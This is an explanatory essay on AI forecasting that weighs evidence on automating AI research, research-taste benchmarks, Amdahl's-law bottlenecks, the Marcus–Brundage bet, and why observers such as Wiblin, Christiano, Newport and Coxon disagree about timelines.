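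METR's evidence on Anthropic also needs discounting. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period. METR also thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if AI goes on to automate more research tasks.

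Successes that forecasters already expected should change their forecasts little. Wiblin had assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so he didn't change his timeline when an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in May. If a major proof by AI had a 0.95 probability if automated research was coming and 0.8 if it wasn't, the proof would raise a 30% forecast of automated research to about 34%. Hundreds of further proofs would add much less than hundreds of independent updates, because they mostly show the same skill.

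Repeated surprises are stronger evidence than a single one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 being better than expected at software engineering is not much of an update by itself, since some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. The next model, Opus 4.6, also exceeded expectations, even though they had already risen, and this was a stronger reason to shorten a timeline.

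### What to write down beforehand

Forecasters can avoid most of these errors if, before a result arrives, they record the gap, the human standard, the test date, and the forecast they would make after each possible result. For humour, the gap might be in writing new jokes for strangers. The standard could be that blind human raters score a model's answers to 200 new Oogiri topics at least as highly as the most popular human answers, with one attempt per topic and no human selection. The test date might be the end of 2027.

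The record should also show whether a gap closed by itself or because a laboratory trained its model to be funny. The second case would be little evidence about AI research. A reader of LaughBench suggested that models would pass once laboratories created a reinforcement-learning environment for jokes. The table starts from the 25% forecast and again uses invented probabilities.

| Result at the end of 2027 | Probability if automated research is coming | If it is not | New forecast |
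|---|---|---|---|
| The gap remains | 0.50 | 0.70 | 19% |
| It closed without special training in jokes | 0.25 | 0.05 | 63% |
| It closed after special training in jokes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |

Each column of probabilities must add up to 1, and the three new forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, must average 25%. If they don't, the forecaster has made a mistake and can correct it before seeing the result. The forecaster may still have trouble deciding which row applies, because laboratories don't always disclose how they trained a model.

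Forecasters often do part of this. Wiblin says it would be a "really big update" if Andon Labs' AI-run businesses made a profit and competed successfully with human managers. He names a gap and a standard, but not a date or the size of the update. Greenblatt (2025) is more precise in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, where he says a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 would have been a sign of the very fast progress he had thought possible. That didn't happen, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

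The forecasting site Metaculus has a format for such records called the conditional pair, in which people forecast a later event twice, once assuming an earlier event happens and once assuming it doesn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) used this format for four of the questions from the extinction study. It would also work for timelines, with the joke test as the earlier event and automated AI research as the later one.

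## Could automation be rapid without these skills?

A missing skill can delay automation even if it isn't a sign of a deeper weakness, because work that needs the skill has to wait for a person. The length of the delay depends on how much of the work needs the skill and whether that work can be done another way. Both differ between AI research, which a few companies are trying to automate in-house, and the wider economy, where AI has to deal with customers, suppliers and regulators.

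### Where AI research needs judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of developing a model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up the computers and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Hardly any of this needs humour. Social skill matters while researchers have to agree on priorities and share computing power, but it would matter much less in a laboratory staffed mainly by AI. Originality and judgement are therefore the skills most likely to delay automation.

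AI seems to need little humour, creativity or social skill when people supply a goal and a way to score progress. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

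A more open-ended experiment gave a similar result. Agents built on Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

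A system with a score to raise can try many ideas and keep whatever works. Judgement matters more when there is no score, or when each attempt takes a lot of time or money.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested judgement directly using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

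It is easier to beat a choice that turned out badly. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. That figure covers the models in general, so Mythos Preview may have done somewhat better. If it also scored 20%, and a fraction w of a researcher's decisions are mistakes, the model would win

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

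of all comparisons. This exceeds one half only if more than about two-thirds of the decisions are mistakes, which seems unlikely for experienced staff. Mythos Preview could still be valuable as a second opinion, provided that the researcher can tell when its suggestion is the better one.

The improvement between models is more informative than either model's score, since both were tested on the same 129 moments. But the sample is small, so the 13-point rise has a margin of error of about 12 points. The judge was also a Claude model, and newer versions of Claude might score higher only because they share more of its preferences.

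### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research projects with no score to optimise. The projects used the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

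The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed technical help only with a bug in the software that ran them. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas failed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways of detecting unfamiliar data, found that none worked in small tests, and argued that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer also read each draft and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again,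 although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into an idea. For forecasting, the label matters less than whether training can fix the problem. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human reviewers later criticised, so laboratories might be able to use such reviews as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

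Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the papers' questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, which they disclose. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way. Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators had given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections should have changed their forecasts only modestly. The study did not include Claude Fable 5, whose AI research abilities Anthropic had deliberately limited, and it predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

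### Measuring research taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from late August, tests the narrower skill of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt confident.

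Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing. The margin of error is about ten points, so Fable's lead over guessing is also uncertain.

The comparison favours the researchers, because the benchmark leaves out the pairs they found hard. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. If experts barely agree on an ordinary pair of proposals, a laboratory may not lose much by letting a model choose. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the experts' favourites would have succeeded as projects. A commenter on *TASTE* adds that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web, so both might do better with more effort.

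Models may be worse at producing ideas than at choosing between them. The research institute Ai2 simulated 12 months of AI research and found the simulated work less varied and less novel than human researchers' work. The weakness arose when the system generated new work, not when it chose research teams or earlier papers to build on. This fits METR's November finding that its staff could use none of the AI evaluations models had designed.

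In October Zvi took a more favourable view, calling AIs good at "the type of research taste we can measure". Even if this is true of newer models, measurable kinds of taste are also the easiest to train, so they may improve first.

Developers are trying to make more scientific work measurable. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes a start-up, Inherent, that is building a small model, Faraday, to direct larger ones in scientific work. For training and testing, Inherent collected research papers and removed key graphs or results, which an AI system must recover by running experiments. This provides the quick feedback that research usually lacks. But each paper already contains a question that somebody thought worth asking, so the exercise may teach a system to answer good questions but not to find them.

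### How slow tasks limit fast ones

Suppose AI never acquires good research taste. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI can do eight days' work of a ten-day project 100 times as fast, those eight days shrink to less than an hour of working time. The other two days remain, so the project finishes 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would finish only 5 times as fast. The table gives other cases.

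| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI is already fast and does 80% of the work, making it ten times faster raises the overall speed-up by only about a third. At that higher speed, extending AI from 80% to 95% of the work more than triples the overall speed-up. Once AI is fast, progress on the tasks it can't yet do therefore matters far more than further progress on coding.

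Anthropic argues that research could accelerate a great deal even if Claude never develops good taste, because setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, automating the rest could make research at most 20 times faster. But Anthropic also describes everyday research, in the same document, as largely a chain of decisions about the next step. If each decision needs human judgement, people will have to do more than 5% of the work, and the AI will keep stopping to wait for them. People could instead let it continue alone, as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, but the agents there made their worst decisions early and then spent days on papers that nobody wanted.

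As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review of that code became a constraint, and employees working with AI now produce more ideas than the company can pursue. Choosing among those ideas takes taste, so automating the rest of the work has made taste more valuable.

### When computing power is the limit

Researchers also have to wait for computers. If half of a project's time is spent running experiments on a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers who did everything else instantly would only double its speed. To go faster, they would have to design experiments that needed less computing.

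Wiblin considers this the main argument against expecting automated research to cause explosive progress. He infers from Anthropic's published material on Mythos that the company regards computing power as a more important input than staff. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. Another researcher told him some tasks that took a year of his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Yet AI advanced at a roughly constant pace over that decade, perhaps because the remaining problems kept getting harder.

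Poor taste slows research more when chips are scarce. An AI mathematician can try thousands of bad arguments with little computing power, but no laboratory can train thousands of large models to see which idea works. *TastyBench* therefore treats taste as a multiplier on computing power, since a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, a researcher with the best taste makes about four times as much progress as one with average taste. So an AI with average taste could replace nearly all the human labour in AI research and still make much less progress than is possible.

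Rates of discovery outside the laboratories give some idea of where cheap AI labour helps most. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from mid-August, found that people were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before and new mathematical results somewhat faster. Discoveries of optimisations, probably the closest of the three to AI research, had not accelerated dramatically. The data include only public discoveries, so they miss any that AI companies keep secret, and they predate the hundreds of mathematical proofs that followed in the autumn.

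### When tasks cannot replace one another

Amdahl's law assumes that every task on a fixed list has to be done. An economy is more flexible, because firms and customers can switch towards whatever becomes cheap. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied automation with a model of growth in which output combines many tasks. In a simplified version, AI does a share s of the tasks and people do the rest:

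output = ((1 − s) × p^ρ + s × a^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here p is the amount done of each human task, and a is the amount done of each automated one. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels for every engine. Aghion and his co-authors emphasise elasticities below 1, where plenty of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

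The table shows the factor by which output grows when AI does 80% of tasks and produces 100 times as much of each. In the middle column, the people whose tasks AI took over do no other work. In the last column, they all move into the remaining 20% of tasks, so five times as much of each human task gets done.

| Elasticity of substitution | Displaced workers idle | Displaced workers move to the human tasks |
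|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 71.4 |

At an elasticity of 0.5 with idle workers, the model's result matches Amdahl's law. Output is capped whenever the elasticity is below 1, but not at 1 or above, where enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human work. Economists who agree about everything AI can do could therefore still disagree about whether output would stay the same or rise 70-fold.

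When the elasticity is below 1, automated tasks also become so cheap that they account for a shrinking share of spending, and most of the money goes to tasks that people still have to do. In later work, Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links and argues that they could delay AI's effect on growth, even if AI improves quickly.

The elasticity of substitution probably differs between skills. An advertisement with a flat joke can still sell a product if the price is low enough, so other work can easily make up for poor humour. But a café manager who forgets to order the bread can't make up for it by doing the rest of the job well.

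### Tasks, projects and jobs

Nobody has measured s for the whole economy, and tests of AI on office work suggest very different values for it. Four of these tests have results for Claude Fable 5, so they can be compared on the same model.

The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. When the test came out in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a benchmark of larger projects, in which human evaluators compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional.

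Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduces a test that gives a model hundreds of files for each task, including emails, Slack messages and meeting notes. Some of the files contradict each other. The model has to produce a document, such as a financial model or board presentation, that meets a list of requirements. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, also runs a test of legal work with tasks from the company Harvey.

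| Test | Standard | Claude Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | AI graders compare it with a professional | Graders prefer the professional less than 5% of the time |
| Center for AI Safety's projects | People compare it with a professional | At least as good on 15.8% of projects |
| AA-Briefcase | Every requirement met | 3% of tasks |
| Harvey's legal tasks | Every requirement met | 14.2% of tasks |

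The same model beats professionals almost every time on one test but loses to them on 84% of projects in another. Human graders may be stricter than AI ones, but the work also differs. GDPval tasks specify exactly what to produce, while in most jobs working that out is part of the employee's task.

AA-Briefcase contains four projects that last several weeks, but they are split into 91 tasks, and the model attempts each one separately without carrying over its earlier submissions. Wiblin's description of the test as a full month of work could therefore mislead readers about what the 3% means. A model left to run a whole project might do worse, because its early mistakes would affect later work. On 31 of the tasks, no model scored above 50%. The weaker models often missed files or submitted unusable work, while the better ones more often overlooked requirements, including some buried in other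 files. Working out from thousands of messages what colleagues want is partly a social skill, though it also takes memory and patience.

These figures are from the middle of 2026. In early December, Fable 5.2 was rated 1781 on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, compared with 1669 for Fable 5.1, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1811. The ratings combine several kinds of score, so they show improvement but not how many tasks the models complete in full. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% on a revised version of the legal test, and that a specialised variant, Astra for Law, scored 20.8%. Even the newest models therefore rarely completed tasks in full, at least in law.

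A low completion rate can rise suddenly. If each task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each requirement 70% of the time completes about 3% of tasks, while one that meets each 95% of the time completes about 60%. The Center for AI Safety's benchmark shows how fast such figures can change. When it came out, the best system completed only 2.5% of projects.

The completion rate is also a poor guide to how much work AI saves. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's version takes one, and 97% of versions need another three hours of repairs. The task then takes 3.9 hours on average, so the person works 2.6 times as fast even though the model completes only 3% of tasks unaided. If the faulty versions have to be redone from scratch, the average is 10.7 hours, which is slower than working without the model. To estimate the economic effect, we would need to know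 how long repairs take, which none of these tests measures.

### Working around a gap

Firms can reorganise a job around what AI can already do, rather than wait until it can do the whole job. Supermarkets replaced the shop assistant who fetched goods and chatted to customers by letting customers fetch their own. An AI manager that can't judge when a barista is overworked could follow a fixed rota and delivery schedule, which needs much less tact. Such changes let AI do a larger share of the work even if the AI itself doesn't improve, but they take time and suit routine businesses better than ones that keep facing new problems.

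People can also do the parts that AI does badly. If AI can't replace the people who do the last 20% of a job but helps them do it twice as fast, the speed-up in the ten-day example rises from 4.8 to 9.3. Anthropic claims that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. By Amdahl's law, if the 100 people work no faster on the remaining tasks, AI must take over at least 90% of the work. The tests of whole projects make Anthropic's claim hard to believe for most companies today, though it may be true of a few software firms.

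Weak humour would rarely prevent automation, because few jobs outside comedy, advertising and some kinds of teaching and entertainment depend on writing good jokes, and people in those jobs could keep writing them. Far more jobs require social skill, which Frey and Osborne counted among their barriers to automation. But much of it consists of short, structured text exchanges, which AI already handles well.

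Automated AI research might also close the gaps that remain. Anthropic suggests that AI could master research taste after failing at it for a time, as it did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. That is plausible if progress depends on a better training method, which faster research could find sooner. It is less plausible if the obstacle is slow feedback, since even a thousand AI researchers would have to wait months to see how a redesigned AI café manager performed. Unless they found a way for AI to learn from much less experience, research would speed up more than progress on the skill.

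Some customers may prefer a person even when AI does the work equally well. A comedian's audience may want to hear about a life somebody has lived, and a patient may want a doctor who can be held responsible. Anthropic writes that more intelligence "can't turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". Making AI funnier or more tactful wouldn't remove this barrier to automation, because these customers want a human involved.

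It is unclear how common this preference is. Claude raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, and readers in the *Know Your Author* experiment gave fiction similar ratings whether or not it was labelled as AI-written. But people who accept AI fiction may still object to an AI therapist. Some people who would choose a human at the same price will accept an AI that costs a hundredth as much.

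## Why do informed observers draw different conclusions?

People who follow the same evidence closely still give dates for AGI that are years or decades apart. Two of them have bet on their disagreement, which makes it unusually easy to see what each counts as general intelligence.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in the bet. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

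At these odds of 10 to 1, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20 ÷ 22). In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, but warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both have pledged to donate their money whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

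The tasks come from Marcus's earlier proposed tests of AGI, excluding those that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Four are things an ordinary adult might do, two need an expert, and four would be hard even for the best people in the world. Both men agree that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

A panel of judges will decide what was technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. AI therefore doesn't fail a task just because no company has tried it. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but may not build ten completely separate systems. These rules could help AI with the writing tasks, since $81 of fine-tuning was enough to make experts prefer GPT-4o's imitations to those of trained writers.

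Marcus has since written an essay called *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and Brundage has founded AVERI, which audits AI companies. This work doesn't determine the score, and the table gives a provisional assessment for late 2026.

| Task | Late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot | Unclear | Older models found the funny parts of stand-up transcripts only about half the time |
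| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met | No direct test, but models are strong at analysing text |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Unclear | Fluent prose that heavy users still rate poorly |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Close | GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, or 70.3% under the standard set-up |
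| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Close | Astra met every requirement on 15.0% of Harvey's legal tasks, a stricter test |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Close | Agents build whole apps from one short prompt, but "bug-free" is a very high standard |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not met | No blind comparison at book length |
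| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not met | No comparison with professional screenwriters |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Disputed | The Riemann proof, on which a mathematician worked with Claude |
| Turn proofs from the literature into a form that software can check | Probably met | The Riemann proof's 17 million lines of Lean |

The last task was originally harder. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the bettors limited it to proofs that build on results already in formal libraries, or close to them. They suggested testing this on 20 papers from different fields, with success on all 20 required. The Riemann proof makes success likely, but it was a new proof, and the task is to translate existing ones.

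Brundage can still win if AI fails two of the tasks. If it writes neither the book nor the screenplay, he needs all eight of the others, and he could lose because models can't tell which scenes in a film are funny. Even if AI had an independent 90% chance of doing each of those eight, it would have only a 43% chance of doing them all (0.9⁸).

The bet may therefore depend on how the judges treat scientific discovery. Zvi reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. He thinks nearly all of them should, because he considers one much more likely than not. But the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and the judges may consider proving an old conjecture a great achievement but not a new paradigm.

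### Losing the bet while AI research is automated

Suppose that by December 2027 AI has not produced a great book, a great screenplay or a discovery that the judges accept, but can do the other seven tasks. Marcus would win, even if AI were by then doing nearly all the research at an AI company. The list has no task in AI research, and only the coding and discovery tasks come near it. Thousands of small improvements to training methods could speed up AI progress enormously even if none of them deserved a Nobel Prize.

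Brundage could also win too early for his victory to mean much about AI research. A laboratory might train a model on fiction until it wrote a book that impressed the judges, while people still chose all the laboratory's experiments.

A reader commenting on the bet thought that the book, screenplay and discovery would each show substantially more than AGI, because so few people could produce them. This is a reasonable objection if AGI means AI that matches capable humans. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for general intelligence, but not that seven would be evidence against it. If Marcus won, AI would have failed to meet a demanding standard by a particular date, which is a poor reason to expect automated AI research to take decades.

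### How other observers read the gaps

Wiblin recorded his forecast on 3 July 2026, months before METR's report on Anthropic and the Riemann proof. He found five reasons in the year's evidence to expect AGI sooner. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research, and Claude Mythos Preview had brought progress forward by about three months.

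His fifth reason was the cost of letting models reason for longer. In January he had worried that AI might soon cost more than the people it replaced. Redwood Research then found that AI still cost about 3% as much as a person on the tasks METR uses, even as those tasks became more substantial.

His only reason to expect AGI later was that AI was still bad at messy real-world work, such as running the café. In January, he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but he thought 2028 was imaginable and 2029 or 2030 plausible. By July, he had moved these estimates about a year earlier, so that 2027 was imaginable and 2028 plausible. He still saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

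He shortened his timeline even though AI is still bad at messy work, which he considers the biggest uncertainty in AI forecasting. He was weighing all the surprises together, and the café was one disappointment among several pleasant or alarming surprises. He also thought AI had improved at messy work, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure".

Wiblin agrees with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government. Christiano wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". He reasoned that no strong quantitative indicator now shows that transformative AI isn't coming soon, which leaves forecasters "flying blind". His claim is weaker than a prediction that transformative AI will arrive within four years, since the same trends may also be consistent with a ten-year timeline.

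The statement Wiblin quotes does not mention humour or creative work, but by its standard a humour gap could hardly rule out a short timeline, because nobody has measured how fast the gap is closing.

Sceptics are more inclined to treat uneven abilities as a sign that today's AI lacks something general. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are more "jagged and limited" than company announcements suggest. Marcus's list fits the same outlook because it tests for breadth, so a system that is superhuman at seven tasks and hopeless at three fails.

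On the strongest version of this view, AGI has less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032. AGI here means AI that matches people at learning from a few examples, working reliably, handling unfamiliar problems and having original ideas. The view holds that larger language models will never do this, so somebody would have to discover a new approach and turn it into AGI within a few years. The obvious reply is that language models went from a little-known research idea in 2018 to a vast industry by 2025, and a successor would start with far more computing power and better tools than they did.

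The figure dates from the autumn of 2025. Since then, coding agents have become useful and the mathematical proofs have appeared, which also weakens the case for such a low number. The argument about learning from few examples has held up better, because AI may have made these advances without getting much better at learning that way.

### Coxon and the Claude that "solved" humour

Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026 after four months. Landymore (2026), in *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*, quotes Coxon's interview with *New York Magazine*. Coxon recalled that when he joined Anthropic, a channel on the company's Slack had a version of Claude trained to solve humour, and colleagues there told him it had succeeded. He replied, "You clearly haven't solved humor."

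The story is weak evidence about Claude's sense of humour. It comes from one former employee and includes neither the jokes nor any ratings of them, and the colleagues may not have been entirely serious. It does suggest that someone at Anthropic had tried to train a model to be funny. If the attempt was large, its failure would count against the idea that laboratories have neglected humour, but it could equally have been a small side project.

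Coxon told the story as an example of groupthink at Anthropic. The remarks that Landymore quotes draw no conclusion from it about timelines.

He gave his warning about catastrophe separately, when he resigned. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. That describes what his colleagues think could happen but gives no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put his own estimate at more than 10% over the next ten years.

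Coxon also expects very rapid progress. He wrote that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he calls himself "definitely a doomer", if the term means someone who thinks people will die unless AI developers change course.

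Coxon was frightened by the prospect of AI directing its own research. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, reports that researchers still had to give models ideas and direction and spend a lot of effort supervising them. Coxon worried that a coming generation of models would have ideas as good as the researchers', so people could just tell it to do good research and leave it running.

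A person can find Claude unfunny and fear this without contradiction. But Coxon has not argued that humour is irrelevant to AI progress, so it would be wrong to cite him for that claim.

People who expect slower progress can still worry about AI. Newport thinks AI can do enormous harm without being superintelligent, and Marcus worries about rapid progress without matching progress on aligning AI with human values. Brundage, who is optimistic about capabilities, thinks there should be "brakes".

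The table also includes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He now expects AGI within two to three years, down from his earlier estimate of three to five years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026).

| Observer | Reading of the gaps | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Weakness at messy work is a reason to expect AGI later | Fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but possibly the mid-2030s |
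| Christiano, March 2026 | None given | One to four years is consistent with trends |
| Marcus, December 2024 | General intelligence includes understanding stories and creative work | Bet that AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 |
| Newport, September 2026 | Abilities are jagged and limited | Agents built on language models will not become superintelligent on their own |
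| Coxon, autumn 2026 | Claude had not solved humour; no link drawn to timelines | Superhuman systems "soon" |
| Hassabis, 2026 | None given | AGI in two to three years |

### Different milestones and explanations

Many of these forecasts are compatible. Suppose AI research is fully automated in 2028 and AI writes its first great screenplay in 2035. Wiblin's plausible date would be right, and Marcus would probably have won his bet. Newport could also be right if the system that automated research was more than a language model. They would appear to disagree mainly because, when asked when "AGI" would arrive, each gave a date for a different milestone. Different milestones also explain much of the gap between the AI Futures Project's dates and the survey medians around 2050.

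Observers who shared a definition could still disagree about why AI is weak at humour and messy work. The cause may be poor feedback, or it may be, as *LaughBench* implies, that AI lacks a general ability that AI research also needs.

Sudden original insights from a model could shift views on both sides. Wiblin would take them more seriously than another mathematical proof reached by methodically trying known techniques. Developers don't directly train models to have such insights, and even brilliant people rarely have them, so they might indicate a deeper understanding that carried over to economics, chemistry or AI research. They would also undermine the claim that language models can only recombine what they have read.

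### Different views of spillover and bottlenecks

Observers also disagree about how much training on code and mathematics improves other skills. If this spillover is strong, Wiblin thinks, more of the same training might bring AI to human level at running a business or a research programme. If it is weak, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain mediocre at running either. The published experiments cover only small models and ordinary chat, so either view could still be right. Laboratories may know more from their own tests, but Wiblin had seen no published results from them.

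Coxon fears that AI will direct its own research, which would require models to get better at coming up with research ideas, whether through spillover from other skills or direct training. Models were still weak at this in open-ended tests in 2026. Observers who think gains in mathematics and code are already improving models' research taste will find his prediction credible, while those who see taste as a separate skill will expect it to take longer.

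Even people who agree on when AI could replace every researcher may disagree about what happens next. Wiblin thinks that if experiments have to wait for chips, replacing all of Anthropic's staff might only double the pace of research, or might multiply it by 10 or 20. He also expects chips to become a wider constraint by 2030. AI companies have expanded quickly partly by taking chips and memory from other uses, such as gaming and phones, and by then they will already be using a huge share of what factories make.

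The forecast then has two likely outcomes, a breakthrough before growth in computing slows or a long period of slow progress afterwards. Small disagreements about the chance of an early breakthrough can produce very different median dates. Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance that AI research will be automated during 2027–2029, spread evenly over the three years, and another gives 45%. Both add two percentage points for each later year. The first forecaster's median is autumn 2029 and the second's is mid-2032.

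### Different starting points and information

People also interpret new evidence from different starting points. Three hypothetical forecasters might put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 0.1%, 10% and 50%. If they agree that a new result is five times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, their forecasts rise to 0.5%, 36% and 83%. The most sceptical forecaster gave the evidence as much weight as the other two did, but will seem to others to have ignored it.

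Three such results would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 11%, if they were independent. A sceptic who sees every new proof and coding record as another display of the same skill will raise their estimate much less. Surprises can also show that a forecaster's method was wrong. Christiano wrote that AI had reached about the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. If he meant that progress had been faster than in about 90% of the futures he had considered, he has reason to trust his older, slower expectations less.

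Some observers have seen evidence that others haven't. Coxon was reacting partly to what he expected of Anthropic's next models and to a conversation with its head of research about the company's plans for the following year. Outsiders can't check such expectations, and insiders may absorb them from colleagues. Coxon complained of groupthink over humour, and groupthink could also affect what employees believe about timelines.

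Financial interests also make these views harder to weigh. Axios reports that Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic sound more valuable. According to Hindustan Times, his critics describe his resignation as part of a campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. Both men have a lot of money riding on how the public sees AI, so neither reaction is strong evidence about how soon AI will automate research.
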